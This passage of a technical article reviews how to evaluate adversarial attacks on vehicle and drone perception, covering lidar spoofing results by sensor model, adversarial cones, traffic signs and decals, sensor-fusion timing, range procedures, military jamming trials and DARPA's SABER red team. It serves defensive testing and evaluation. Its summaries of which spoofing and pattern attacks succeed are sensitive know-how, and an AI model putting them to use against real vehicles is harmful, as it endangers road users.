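A radar with protection against false echoes may also reject the bench's simulated cars. If the evaluators switch the protection off to make the bench work, they are no longer testing the system that will be fielded. It is better to change the simulator so that it returns the radar's own signal with as little alteration as possible. A bench is also of little use for studying how jamming spreads over real terrain, which military testers do on outdoor ranges.

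### What a lidar bench must reproduce

The German research institute Fraunhofer IMS is developing *ATLAS*, a lidar bench with a screen in the sensor's field of view. The screen receives the laser pulses and sends back the responses of virtual objects, with the same sun, rain or fog in every run.

A lidar bench needs very fine timing, because an error of 1 ns moves a point by 15 cm. The echo from a 5 cm deep dent in an adversarial object arrives only a third of a nanosecond later than the echo from the surface around it, so a bench with steps of 1 ns could not reproduce the dent. *A design and demonstration of target simulator for Lidar* (2024) describes a device with delays from 2 ns to 4 microseconds in steps as small as 0.04 ns, or 6 mm of distance. The bench also has to match each echo to the correct beam, because a mismatch puts the point in the wrong direction.

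The lidar must accept the reply as its own light. Some lidars send two pulses per measurement and check the interval between the echoes. Nonaka, Matsuno and colleagues (2026), in *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit*, present a prototype chip that is designed to check the relative strength of the two pulses as well:

$$|\Delta\hat{t} - \Delta t| \le \tau \quad\text{and}\quad |\hat{r} - r| \le \epsilon$$

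Here Δ*t* and *r* are the interval and strength ratio that the lidar sent, the symbols with hats are the values it measured, and τ and ε are the tolerances. If the lidar sends pulses with strengths of 5 and 3 but the bench's light source can't exceed 4, the lidar measures a ratio of 1.33 instead of 1.67 and may reject a legitimate virtual car.

Some defences also need the raw signal, so a bench that injects finished point clouds can't test them. A lidar records how the returning light varies over time (the waveform) and usually keeps only the strongest peak as a point. In *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks*, Yoshida, Sato and colleagues (2026) found that waveforms still contained usable echoes when jamming had made the point cloud random. Their network, trained only on synthetic data, reconstructed hidden vehicles at rates of 92% in static tests and 73% while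 driving.

The same defence could also raise false alarms on an optical bench. An attacker's beam covers the whole lidar, so receivers that measure at the same time record the same pulses, whereas real echoes differ from one receiver to the next. The defence relies partly on this difference to detect attacks. If a bench lights the whole sensor with a single source, its legitimate targets will look like an attack.

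Testing for electromagnetic interference needs different equipment, because a purely optical bench would miss it. In *PhantomLiDAR*, Jin, Jiang and colleagues (2025) studied how such interference can manipulate a lidar's output. *MirrorGuard* (2026) reports that the lidar in the CARLA simulator produces no mirror reflections because it treats every surface as matt. The researchers had to add a second virtual lidar to calculate where the reflected beams would go. An evaluator who put a mirror in the unmodified simulator would find no effect, even if the mirror would affect a real lidar.

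### What spoofing measurements show

Spoofing a lidar means firing laser pulses at it to add false points or drown out real ones. Most early experiments used one model, the Velodyne VLP-16. *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* (Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues, 2023) extended the measurements to nine lidars from two generations. Many newer models randomize the timing of their pulses, and one used pulse coding, which checks the interval between paired pulses. Manufacturers introduced both features to stop lidars from interfering with each other.

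The table gives the share of points that a removal attack, which drowns out real echoes, eliminated within the sector it affected.

| Lidar | Protection | Points removed |
|---|---|---|
| Velodyne VLP-16 | None | 78% |
| Velodyne VLP-32c | None | 72% |
| Livox Horizon | Random timing | 80% |
| Intel RealSense L515 | Random timing | 91% |
| RoboSense Helios | Random timing | 25% |
| Ouster OS1-32 | Random timing | 44%, in a sector under 1° wide |
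| Hesai XT32 | Pulse coding | 2% |

Two of the low results reflect the test conditions more than the lidar's resistance to attack. The researchers had no laser that matched the Ouster's wavelength, so they removed only 28 points. The Helios has an unusually tall field of view, and in the part that matters on a road, its losses were similar to those of other models. Equipment can also explain differences between studies. With better-focused optics, Sato and colleagues added more than 6,500 false points to the VLP-16 from 10 metres away outdoors, while an earlier team had added fewer than 1,000. Evaluators should check that their spoofer works on a model known to be vulnerable before they call a lidar robust.

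Random timing protected much better against false objects, because a convincing car needs points at chosen distances. Sato and colleagues applied the timing variations they had measured to simulated point clouds of a car. Five detectors reported the false car in 80% to 100% of cases without random timing, and in 16% to 34% on average with it. They counted an attack as successful if the detection overlapped the intended position at all, so a stricter definition would give lower rates.

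The benefit also depended on the detector's training. The researchers tested five versions of the PointPillars detector, each trained on different data. With random timing, attacks succeeded on average 10% of the time against one version and 100% of the time against another, which would report a car from as few as ten scattered points. Testing the lidar alone therefore can't show how well the perception system resists false objects.

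By contrast, pulse coding at the level measured on the XT32 lowered the success of removal attacks by 63% on average but that of false-object attacks by only 3%. A requirement that specifies only resistance to "lidar spoofing" would not distinguish between the two.

### What 2025 and 2026 added

*On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack designed to work against pulse coding. Within a sector 20° wide and 16° high, it removed 96% of the XT32's points and 100% of those of another coded lidar, the Hesai AT128. The earlier figure of 2% for the XT32 was correct for one attack, but it was a poor guide to what an adversary could achieve after studying the protection.

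They also tested lidars on a car driven manually at up to 60 km/h past a pedestrian standing beside the lane. The table shows the results for the Livox Horizon, which has random timing but no pulse coding.

| Distance to pedestrian | Detected without attack | Attack success at 60 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 76% | 100% |
| 40–50 m | 89% | 100% |
| 20–30 m | 100% | 96% |
| 10–20 m | 100% | 85% |
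| Under 10 m | 50% | 85% |

The last row shows why attackable cases matter. If the 85% is the share of all frames in which the detector missed the pedestrian, and the attack didn't restore any detections, then the detector would have missed the pedestrian in 50 of every 100 frames without the attack. The attack caused misses in 35 of the other 50, or 70%.

At 60 km/h, the attack designed for pulse coding succeeded every time against the AT128 until the car was 40 metres from the pedestrian, but only about half the time at 20 metres. The success rate fell mainly because the attackers' receiver sometimes failed to register the lidar's pulses. An evaluator shouldn't treat that drop as a strength of the lidar, because an attacker with better equipment could remove it.

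In a separate removal test, driving software controlled the vehicle and failed to detect a car-sized obstacle. Sato and colleagues limited the speed to 5 km/h for safety and used the older VLP-32c lidar. The measurements at 60 km/h show how a newer sensor is affected, and the slow test shows that software can act on corrupted data. Neither shows how a fully automated car with a newer lidar would behave at 60 km/h.

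Vehicles also use lidar to work out where they are. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) reports that spoofing diverted a moving vehicle from its planned path whichever of three major localisation algorithms it used. Evaluators should therefore record the vehicle's estimated position as well as its detections. *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026) describes a stronger attack on localisation, but notes that the attack depends heavily on the lidar's design and that random timing remains an effective defence against injected points.

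The chip by Nonaka and colleagues, which builds protection into the sensor, is promising but unfinished. With a pedestrian at 40 metres, 73% of measurements survived an attack, compared with none when the check was off. The researchers scanned the scene at two laser strengths and applied the check afterwards on a computer, so they haven't shown the chip running the check live. They tested indoors against one attack, and an adversary who relays the lidar's own pulses would require further defences.

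Evaluators can use such measurements to screen detection software before they book a bench. *ATLAS* (2026), a benchmark unrelated to the Fraunhofer bench of the same name, contains more than 460,000 point clouds from 195 drives, with simulated attacks modelled on the physical ones. Evaluators can use it to compare detectors on equal terms, but a new lidar may respond differently from the sensors on which the simulations are based.

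### Keeping several sensors in agreement

When a system combines camera, radar and lidar data (sensor fusion), the bench has to show every sensor the same scene at the same time. Suppose a car drives at 30 m/s towards a parked van and the lidar's input is 50 milliseconds late. The car covers 1.5 metres in that time, so when the camera shows the van at 40 metres, the lidar shows it at 41.5 metres. If the software pairs only detections within a metre of each other, it may treat the van as unconfirmed and ignore it, and testers can mistake this bench error for a successful attack.

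A clean run doesn't always expose a timing fault, because the computer may need an extra 50 milliseconds to render an adversarial object, and that delay occurs only in the attacked runs. A run with a harmless object of similar complexity, rendered by the same program, is a better control. Evaluators should also log when each sensor receives its input, not just when the simulator sends it.

To find out how much delay matters, testers can run the clean scene with offsets of 0, 10, 20, 50 and 100 milliseconds and note the offset at which detections begin to fail. The bench's own offset should stay well below that value. The test has to include objects with a high relative speed, because the distance to a car travelling ahead at the same speed doesn't change, so a delay would go unnoticed.

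A spinning lidar doesn't capture the scene in one instant. If it turns ten times a second, a car at 30 m/s travels 3 metres during each turn. Driving software often corrects the points for this movement. If a bench freezes the virtual scene for a whole turn, the points need no correction, and software that applies one distorts them.

Aligning the sensors' views in space matters as much as synchronising them. The bench must present the scene to a lidar on the roof, a camera behind the windscreen and a radar in the bumper from each sensor's own location. If it rotates one view by 1°, an object 50 metres away appears to shift by almost 90 cm. A monitor in front of the camera can also interfere with the other sensors by reflecting radar and laser signals. Testing the sensors in separate enclosures avoids this interference, but leaves out effects such as the bumper's influence on the radar.

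Inputs are easier to keep aligned when a single simulator supplies them all in place of real sensors. Yuan and Kurdahi built a bench of this kind, on which the simulator supplied all the camera images ten times a second. Such a bench can't be used to check whether the clocks of the real sensors drift apart.

Disagreement between sensors doesn't prove an attack, even when the alignment is perfect. According to *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025), many defences treat a lidar object that the camera can't see as a sign of spoofing, although a mirror can also produce such an object. Tests of these defences should include ordinary reflective surfaces, such as shop windows, to measure false alarms.

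### The 2021 test of camera-lidar fusion

In *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) altered the shape of a traffic cone to affect both the camera image and the lidar points. They computed the shape with full knowledge of the detection networks in Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system. Their work challenged the view, common among engineers, that sensor fusion is itself a defence because an adversary can't deceive every sensor at once.

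In the simulation, a cone stood in the middle of a single-lane road and Apollo drove towards it at 30 km/h. The car hit the adversarial cone in all 100 runs and stopped for a normal cone in all of another 100. The logs showed that both the camera and the lidar software had missed the adversarial cone in every frame, so fusion had no correct detection to use.

The normal cone was a good control, and the result refuted the assumption for that version of Apollo in that simulator. The road, speed and cone were the same in every run, and the car's path varied only slightly, so the runs show that the crash was repeatable but not that it would happen on other roads.

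The researchers also ran physical tests, driving a lidar-equipped car around a printed adversarial cube 75 cm wide. The lidar software detected the cube in 1 of 108 frames, compared with 84 of 99 for an ordinary cube. To test camera and lidar together, they used a cone about one-seventh of full size, with an iPhone as the camera and a VLP-16 as the lidar. The system detected the normal cone at 19 of 20 positions but missed the adversarial cone at 18 of those 19.

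The use of a small model makes the results less certain. The researchers scaled the lidar measurements up to full size, which also enlarged a 1 cm error to nearly 7 cm. They chose the area where the normal cone was easiest to detect, at a distance equivalent to 3 to 3.5 metres, but a car at 30 km/h has to react much earlier. They did not test a complete vehicle in the physical world because of cost and safety.

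A bench with real sensors could fill part of this gap. A car camera facing a screen would add the lens, exposure control and image processing, and a lidar bench with fine enough timing would add the receiver and its noise. If both ran on the same clock as the driving software, evaluators could see whether the two sensors still lose the cone in the same frames. The simulated car stops only if it detects the cone in time, so even a few detections at 20 metres could prevent a crash. Adding a radar would show whether a third sensor detects the cone when the other two miss it.

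However, the bench would still calculate how the cone reflects light and laser pulses. To include the effects of the plastic, the paint and small printing errors, the evaluators have to put a full-size printed cone in front of the real camera and lidar.

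## Running the test on an outdoor range

Range tests use the real system and the real object, so nobody has to model how ink reflects sunlight or how a lens blurs a pattern. But evaluators lose much of their control over the conditions, so most of the procedure is meant to keep things like a low sun or a faulty jammer from distorting the measured effect of the attack.

### Choosing the cases and surveying the site

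Range time is scarce, so evaluators can run only a small share of their simulated and bench cases outdoors. Running only the attacks that worked best indoors can show that some of them fail outdoors, but it will miss any attack that failed indoors and would work outdoors. Jendrny's sticker test had this gap. For thirty outdoor cases, a reasonable mix would be fifteen strong attacks, ten borderline ones and five drawn at random from the attacks that failed. A borderline case might be a sticker that delays detection until the car is almost at its stopping distance, where a small error in the simulation could change the result.

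The crew then measures the position and orientation of every sign, target and emitter, and marks the path that the vehicle will follow. Turning a sign 10° away from head-on makes it look only 1.5% narrower to the camera, but it swings the sun's reflection off a glossy surface by 20°, which can add or remove glare in the image.

During each pass, instruments separate from the system under test should record where the vehicle and the objects really are. If the evaluators rely on the car's own navigation system and the attack disturbs it, the detection distances for those passes will be wrong. A separate satellite receiver with correction signals can locate a car to within a few centimetres. Jamming satellite navigation on the range disables that receiver too, so the crew then needs laser trackers, radar or cameras at surveyed points. Dounglomchan's *Arctic Experiment Explores Ways To Close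 Air Surveillance Gaps* describes a similar check in a sensor trial over the Gulf of Alaska and the Bering Sea, which involved no deception. Researchers compared the sensor's detections with the known positions of military aircraft that took part.

The timestamps in the car's log must also match those from the range's instruments. At 50 km/h, an offset of a tenth of a second shifts every detection distance by 1.4 metres.

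### Clean, control and adversarial passes

Each comparison needs a clean pass, a pass with the size-matched control, and an adversarial pass. The crew should run the three close together because the light changes quickly. Suppose a team drives 20 clean passes in the morning and 20 adversarial passes in late afternoon, with the sun low behind the sign. If the low sun alone causes 5 misses, a harmless sticker will appear to succeed 25% of the time.

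A simple remedy is to group the passes in blocks of three and randomize the order within each block. This also protects against gradual changes, such as the camera warming up or the safety driver learning where the sign is and braking earlier. Where possible, neither the driver nor the person scoring the logs should know which kind of pass each one is.

Some systems carry information from one pass to the next. For example, a car may keep displaying the last speed limit it read. The crew should reset the system between passes and check that it is working before the next one starts. They should also write down, before testing, the grounds for discarding a pass, such as a speed more than 3 km/h off target. Otherwise they may be tempted to discard passes with inconvenient results.

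Clean passes are just as important for drones. At a July 2026 exercise in the Mojave Desert, some systems overheated in the sun, and both hills and jammers interrupted video links, according to Fakti.bg's *WSJ*, a summary of a Wall Street Journal report. Without clean flights over the same ground at about the same hour, nobody could tell how much of the trouble jamming caused.

### What to log, and what counts as failure

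If the only record is that a car failed to brake, engineers can't tell which part of the system failed. The detector may have missed the object, the tracking software may have discarded a brief detection, or the planner may have ignored a correct one. Engineers can use object lists and confidence scores to tell these causes apart. Raw sensor data is also worth keeping because they can replay it through later software versions, though only as an open-loop test.

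Testers of commercial systems can often see only the final output. An extra camera on the dashboard helps them rule out ordinary causes of that output, such as a passing truck, but it doesn't record the images from the system's own camera.

The requirement defines the main error, but a range test can also produce late detections, missing responses, and system crashes or restarts. The evaluators should decide how to score each of these before the first pass. An early test on a production car shows how much the results depend on these scoring decisions.

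### From a television to a test track: the 2019 traffic-sign campaign

Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, tried to make a commercial car misread speed-limit signs. They had no access to the car's network, so they computed altered signs that fooled their own networks and hoped they would also fool the car's. They expected fewer than 5% to work. At that rate, they would have had to print and handle hundreds of full-size signs to find a few that worked.

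To reduce the number, they added a screening step they called "TV in the loop". They showed each altered sign on a television and photographed it from 7 to 15 metres away, at angles of up to 45° to the side and 15° vertically. They also photographed the unaltered sign from each position. They then classified the photographs using a network with a different design from the ones used to compute the signs. The car's own system would have been a better test, but it works only while the car is moving.

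Each sign's score was its attack success rate, with each camera position as a case. One sign photographed from 28 positions scored 0.96.

| Stage | Number of altered signs |
|---|---|
| Shown on the television | About 1,500 |
| Scored above 0.9 | About 100 |
| Printed at full size | A smaller set, size not stated |
| Fooled the car | About 40% of the printed signs |

Morgulis and colleagues chose the printed signs by hand, looking for high scores and varying degrees of visible alteration. They placed them among clean signs around the SMART Range, a test track in Israel's Negev desert, and drove several laps at 30 to 70 km/h. Lane position varied between laps, and the light changed because the laps took several hours. They recorded the sign system's output from the car's internal network and filmed the drive with a dashboard camera.

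When shown an altered sign, the car read the original speed limit, read the false limit the researchers had chosen, did not react, or had its sign recognition freeze for about a minute. Morgulis and colleagues counted the false limit and the freeze as successful attacks. They counted a lack of reaction as a failed attack because they considered ignoring an adversarial sign a valid way to deal with it.

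That is a reasonable choice for testing whether an attacker can plant a false speed limit, but it is wrong if the car is required to recognise the limit, because a driver who relies on the display gets no warning of a 30 km/h zone. Suppose, in a hypothetical test with 20 printed signs, that the car reads a false limit on 6, freezes on 2, ignores 5 and reads 7 correctly.

| What counts as a successful attack | Result |
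|---|---|
| False limit only | 6/20 = 30% |
| False limit or freeze | 8/20 = 40% |
| Any failure to read the correct limit | 13/20 = 65% |

The freeze was unexpected, and the researchers couldn't find its cause without access to the system's internals. The successful signs had the same effect on almost every lap, so coincidence is unlikely. But a freeze also affects the results for later signs, because the car will appear to ignore every sign it passes, and at 50 km/h it travels more than 800 metres in a minute. Evaluators should exclude those signs from the count or repeat the passes after a restart.

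The 40% success rate applies to signs that had already passed two rounds of selection. If it held for all of the roughly 100 high-scoring signs, 40 of the 1,500 signs would have worked on the car, or less than 3%. Some of the other 1,400 might also have worked, but they were never tested on the track, so the success rate for altered signs in general is unknown. To estimate it, the researchers would have had to print and test a random sample of the rejected signs, which would also have shown how much the television screening raised the success rate.

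The selected rate is still useful for judging the threat from a capable adversary, who would also screen many signs and print only the best. If each sign independently has a 40% chance of working, an adversary who puts up three has a 78% chance that at least one will work. But Morgulis and colleagues don't report how often the car read the clean signs correctly on the track, and they had no control signs with random alterations of similar strength. They also tested only one car, in 2019, so the result is weak evidence about cars now on sale.

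### Virtual obstacles for a real car

A track test can include simulated obstacles. In vehicle-in-the-loop testing, instruments measure the car's position and send it to a simulator, which places a virtual copy of the car at the same point in a virtual street. The simulator calculates what the sensors would detect there and sends it to the car as injected data or through a screen or signal generator. If the car brakes, its new position goes back to the simulator and the loop repeats. Evaluators can therefore put a virtual pedestrian in front of a real car, with its real brakes and tyres, without endangering anyone. The loop has to be fast because any delay makes the pedestrian appear in the wrong place relative to the car.

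*MetAdv* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a platform that combines this kind of testing with adversarial attacks. Its top layer provides the attacks and controls the evaluation, its middle layer runs the CARLA simulator, and its bottom layer passes control commands from the simulation to physical vehicles. Its attack library contains 23 attacks on sensor data and 10 that put adversarial patterns on virtual objects. A language model can also generate dangerous behaviour for other road users. The supported vehicles range from two small laboratory robots to cars by Tesla, Xiaomi, XPeng and Luxeed.

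The three-page paper demonstrates the system but reports no measurement of how well its virtual and physical parts agree. It doesn't show, for example, whether a camouflage pattern that hides a car in CARLA also hides a real car painted with it, or whether a physical car brakes at the same point as its virtual copy. So the platform's ability to connect to a Tesla isn't evidence that its simulated results hold for a Tesla. Evaluators also need to check which parts of the car each physical run uses. If the simulator calculates the steering and the car only carries it out, the run tests the steering hardware but not the car's cameras.

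MetAdv can record each time a human driver takes over, and Liu and colleagues suggest comparing takeover rates to judge robustness. Takeovers reflect real consequences better than a detection score does, but they also depend on the driver. A driver who expects an attack will probably intervene earlier. A fair comparison needs drivers who don't know which passes are adversarial, with a second safety driver or automatic braking in case they react too late.

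### Jamming is not deception

Much military range testing concerns electronic warfare, and readers can easily mistake reports of it for reports of perception testing. A jammer drowns out radio signals, so it can stop a drone from receiving satellite navigation or cut its link to the operator, but the drone's camera still works. Deceiving a perception system requires changing what a sensor records or how the software interprets it.

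| Interference | What it affects | What the test mainly measures |
|---|---|---|
| Jamming satellite navigation | The receiver that calculates position | Navigation without satellites |
| Jamming the data link | Radio contact with the operator | Operation without human control |
| False satellite signals | The position that the receiver calculates | Resistance to false navigation data |
| Decoy, adversarial pattern or laser aimed at a sensor | Detection and classification of objects | Resistance to deception of perception |

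Jamming can still make a drone rely more on perception. Without satellite navigation, the drone may have to find its way by comparing camera images with a map, and without a data link it has to recognise the target by itself. A failure may then reveal a weakness in perception, but nobody has tried to deceive the perception system.

Some trials combine several types of attack. *DOD, International Partners Test Robotic Vehicles & Sensors in Joint Trial* (Cooper, 2024) reports that in late 2023, Australian scientists simulated electronic-warfare, electro-optical and navigation attacks on British and American robotic ground vehicles in South Australia. In a combined test, evaluators also need to run each type of attack separately, or they can't tell which one caused a failure.

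### The 2025 Alaska drone trials

In June 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for commercial technology, spent four days testing prototype attack drones near Fairbanks. *Jammed and confused* (Albon, 2025) explains that officials wanted to know whether the drones could find and hit targets while soldiers jammed their navigation and communications. Two companies, AeroVironment and Dragoon, flew long-range drones meant to recognise a target and crash into it.

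Stockman reports in *Drones are key to winning wars now. The U.S. makes hardly any* that AeroVironment's prototype never hit a target after its satellite navigation was blocked. One of the company's drones crashed into a mountainside and narrowly missed the soldiers operating the jammers. Dragoon's drone had engine and navigation trouble, but on the last day it recognised an armoured personnel carrier and hit it.

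The organisers counted the hit as a success, although the carrier was not the intended target. It was a success for a developer who wants to know only whether a prototype can recognise and strike any vehicle. In a perception test it would be a serious error, since the vehicle could have belonged to the drone's own side. A scoring rule written before the flights would have had to distinguish between hitting any vehicle and hitting the intended one.

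C4ISRNET's *Pentagon unit seeks Ukraine-like conditions for drone testing* (2025) reports that the soldiers' jamming equipment, much of it more than 20 years old, had little effect at first. The soldiers tried it out on the first day while the companies flew baseline flights. By the end of the second day the jamming was working better, partly because the soldiers had switched from jamming the control links to jamming satellite navigation. Flights from different days therefore faced different attacks. A drone that flies well past an ineffective jammer has not shown that it can resist jamming, so the crew should measure the jamming signal along the flight path and record its strength for every pass.

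Trent Emeneker, who ran the project, told Albon it was too early to explain the failures because the effects of jamming and software faults were hard to separate without analysing the data. This is to be expected with immature prototypes. Repeated flights without jamming would show how often a drone fails by itself, and testers could use internal logs to determine whether it lost its position, failed to recognise the target, or recognised it but steered badly.

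### SABER: attacking the whole system in the field

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research agency, has a programme aimed more directly at perception. Its solicitation, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), argues that most demonstrations of attacks on AI took place under controlled conditions, where researchers often had full access to the model and complete control of its input. In the field, an adversary has to gain that access, and a printed pattern has to work despite glare, weather and changing angles. SABER is meant to build a red team, a group that plays the adversary, and to develop methods that other military testers can reuse.

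The plan has two exercises. In the first, the red team tries to slow down an autonomous ground vehicle, which will probably carry cameras, thermal sensors, satellite navigation, lidar and radar. In the second, the team tries to make autonomous helicopter-type drones fail at reconnaissance or strike missions. Each exercise lasts nine months and includes four week-long experiments. The first experiment uses only existing techniques and sets the baseline.

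SABER's red team may use hacking or radio signals to corrupt sensor data or alter the model, but the result must be an error by the AI, so taking over the steering directly doesn't count. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) adds that the experiments will cover several levels of access to the model and that the red team must consider effects on more than one sensor.

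DARPA scores the red team with the formula

$$\text{effectiveness} = \frac{1}{\theta_P P + \theta_T T + \theta_C C}$$

*P* is the system's performance under attack divided by its performance without an attack. *T* and *C* are the time and cost of the attack, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and the θ values are weights that add up to 1. Suppose a vehicle averages 20 km/h without an attack and 12 km/h with one, so *P* is 0.6. If *T* is 0.5, *C* is 0.4 and the weights are equal, the effectiveness is 2.

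The target for the last experiment is 40% above the baseline, which would be 2.8 here. The red team could reach it without slowing the vehicle any further, by cutting *T* to 0.3 and *C* to 0.17. The formula suits DARPA's purpose, because a cheap, quick attack is a greater threat than an equally harmful one that takes months. But measuring how much perception degrades requires *P* on its own and the detection logs, since mud or a cautious planner can also slow the vehicle.

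By early December 2026, DARPA had awarded contracts but published no results from the exercises. BAE Systems received $3.9 million (Military Aerospace, *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning*, 2026). In May, the software company Kitware announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests (Kitware, 2026). Detailed results may never appear, because participants in the exercises need a Secret clearance and DARPA must approve any publication.

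### Army ranges open to companies

Small companies have found it hard to get range time. C4ISRNET reports that many military ranges lack equipment for electronic-warfare tests, while advanced ones such as White Sands in New Mexico are in heavy demand. In August 2026 the Army opened four ranges in the United States to private companies, along with one in Morocco run with partners. Companies don't need an existing government contract, according to the U.S. Army's *Army opens premier test ranges to private industry for rapid innovation* (2026), though the Army doesn't guarantee them a particular place or date.

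By mid-November the Army had completed 15 tests and planned 14 more, the news site MeriTalk reports. The Army had also added two sites in Indiana. Companies waited an average of about 33 days for access, against a goal of 30.

One of the ranges, Camp Grayling in Michigan, was due to host an electronic-warfare event in the week of 13 September, under conditions modelled on those in Ukraine. An Army general later said an event there had used 17 emitters to simulate threats, and that companies could adjust their systems and test again.

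Adjusting and retesting a drone is an efficient way to improve it, but it makes the results harder to interpret. Each change creates a new system under test, and the developers may have tuned it to the particular emitters used in the earlier rounds. Organisers could guard against this by holding back a few emitters until a final round, after the companies have stopped making changes.

The Army describes the contested conditions at these ranges as satellite-navigation denial and communications jamming. Neither tests whether a drone's camera can tell a tank from an inflatable decoy, so a company that wants to test this should ask whether it can bring its own decoys, controls and scoring rules.

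### What a range cannot supply

Evaluators can't control the weather on an outdoor range. A team that needs dense fog and a low sun may wait for weeks, and the fog may lift after two passes. The location also limits which conditions are available. The Alaska site had nearly 21 hours of daylight in late June, which allowed long working days but left almost no darkness to test in. Sprinklers and fog machines can reproduce some missing conditions, usually over a short stretch of road.

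Time also limits the number of repetitions. If each pass takes five minutes, including the return to the start, an eight-hour day allows 96 passes, or 32 blocks of clean, control and adversarial passes. Running one block for each of the 972 scenarios in the first set of the NIST stop-sign study would take about 30 days, even with no breakdowns or changes in the weather. One block per scenario would also be too few to estimate any scenario's failure rate reliably, which often takes more runs than newcomers expect.

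Live jamming is also limited because radio signals spread beyond the range. In the United States, organisers need approval for tests that interfere with satellite navigation or communications, and the aviation authorities warn pilots about scheduled tests. However, Vincent (2026), in *Director of GPS Innovation Alliance warns of risks to civilians*, reports complaints of tests held without notice and of tests that disrupted aircraft despite a notice. On 14 May 2026, an air ambulance crashed into a ridge in New Mexico after losing satellite navigation during military jamming exercises at White Sands, killing all four people on board. Investigators have not yet determined the probable cause.

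Finally, an outdoor test can reveal the attack to others. Anyone within range of a jammer can record its signal, and a satellite or passing drone can photograph a decoy or a pattern on a vehicle's roof. A country that learns of a new attack can then copy it or prepare a defence. Crews can cover objects between passes and lower the transmitter's power, but a weaker signal may no longer represent the real threat. Military testers therefore have reason to keep their most sensitive attacks in shielded chambers and on closed benches, so some of the attacks they most want to understand may be the least tested outdoors.

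## How many runs are needed, and what a null result shows

When an attack fails in every run, the system may resist it, the evaluators may have run too few trials, or the attack may have been badly made. The decal study by Shrestha and colleagues helps distinguish these explanations, because it includes a physical test that was too small and an attack that the researchers had to repair.

### The printed-decal study

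The researchers rendered aerial images of ten vehicle models in a simulated city. They used seven of the models to compute the decals and kept the other three, a box truck and two pickups, for testing. The 2,534 test images show these three vehicles from 19 to 63 metres up and up to 70° from straight down, at three times of day in clear weather. The researchers ran the images through eleven networks. They gave one of these, CLIPSeg, three different text prompts, for a total of thirteen test conditions.

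The control was an ordinary cargo marking of the same size in the same place. The table shows the results for the decal computed from printable colours. The net figures come from unrounded rates.

| Network | Adversarial decal | Control decal | Net attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Segmentation** | | | |
| DeepLabv3-R101 | 76.8% | 17.3% | 59.6% |
| FCN-R50 | 19.3% | 1.2% | 18.1% |
| SegFormer-B0 | 12.7% | 0.1% | 12.7% |
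| UPerNet-ConvNeXt-T | 5.8% | 1.0% | 4.8% |
| UPerNet-Swin-T | 3.9% | 0.3% | 3.6% |
| SegFormer-B2 | 1.7% | 0.0% | 1.7% |
| CLIPSeg, "a car" | 43.3% | 32.6% | 10.6% |
| CLIPSeg, "a parked car" | 42.1% | 37.0% | 5.1% |
| CLIPSeg, "a vehicle seen from above" | Undefined | Undefined | Undefined |
| **Detection** | | | |
| RetinaNet | 5.1% | 3.4% | 1.7% |
| Faster R-CNN | 2.9% | 1.1% | 1.8% |
| FCOS | 5.3% | 4.9% | 0.4% |
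| YOLOv8n | 4.1% | 3.7% | 0.5% |

The highest rate, DeepLabv3-R101's 59.6%, applies to about a quarter of the test set, because the model located only 27% of the vehicles in the clean images.

For the physical test, the researchers printed the decal at a reduced size, put it on two die-cast model vehicles and photographed each scene with and without it. If an object and its distance from the camera shrink by the same factor, the object stays the same size in the image, so a model photographed up close can stand in for a vehicle seen from a drone. They took 24 pairs of photographs under three kinds of lighting, 21 of which matched altitudes covered in the simulation. RetinaNet found the vehicle in all 21 clean photographs and in all 21 with the decal.

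The test provides little evidence about segmentation, where the simulated attack was strongest. SegFormer-B0 outlined the vehicle accurately enough in only 5 of the 24 clean photographs, which left too few cases to report a rate. The photographs also show small model vehicles from almost directly above, indoors and on a driveway, with the decal on a pickup's cargo bed, so the test did not include flying a drone over a full-size vehicle.

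### What 21 failed attacks can rule out

If an attack succeeds with probability *p* in each independent run, the chance that it fails in all *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which this chance drops to 5%:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

After 21 failures in 21 runs, the 95% upper limit on the success rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/21), or 13.3%. The simulated success rate for views from nearly overhead was 12.1%, which is below the limit. If the printed decal worked at that rate, 21 failures in a row would still happen about 7% of the time. The result is therefore consistent with an attack that never works in print or one that works as well in print as in simulation.

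| Independent runs, all without a success | 95% upper limit on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 7 | 35% |
| 21 | 13.3% |
| 24 | 11.7% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Three more independent failures would have excluded the simulated rate of 12.1%. But planning for only 24 runs is risky, because a single success would raise the number needed to 38. If the true rate were 5%, less than half the simulated rate, all 24 attacks would fail only 29% of the time. Shrestha and colleagues suggest about 100 attackable pairs. If 12 of 100 attacks succeeded, the 95% interval would run from about 6% to 20%, which would distinguish the simulated rate from zero but not estimate it precisely.

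The same arithmetic applies to the stop-sign requirement in the second section, which allowed failures in 5% of approaches. To show with 95% confidence that a system meets it, evaluators need 59 attackable approaches with no failures, or 93 with one. At 32 blocks of passes a day, 59 approaches take about two days on the range. The evaluators should decide before they start whether they will extend the test after a failure, since adding runs until the result looks good invalidates the confidence limit. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) includes a much stricter assessor, whose starting assumptions mean that no number of later successes can restore confidence after one failure.

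Exclusions matter a lot in small samples. One decal did hide a vehicle, but the researchers excluded that pair because its equivalent altitude was below the simulated range. Two of the three excluded pairs were attackable. Adding those two gives 1 success in 23 and raises the upper limit to 19%. Altitude is a fair reason to exclude a pair if the evaluators set the range before they see the results.

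### Runs that are not independent

The 21 pairs came from only seven camera poses. Photographs from one pose share the same viewing angle, distance and model, so three failures from the same pose are weaker evidence than three from different poses. If the results within a pose were always identical, the test would contain seven independent runs, and the upper limit would be 35%.

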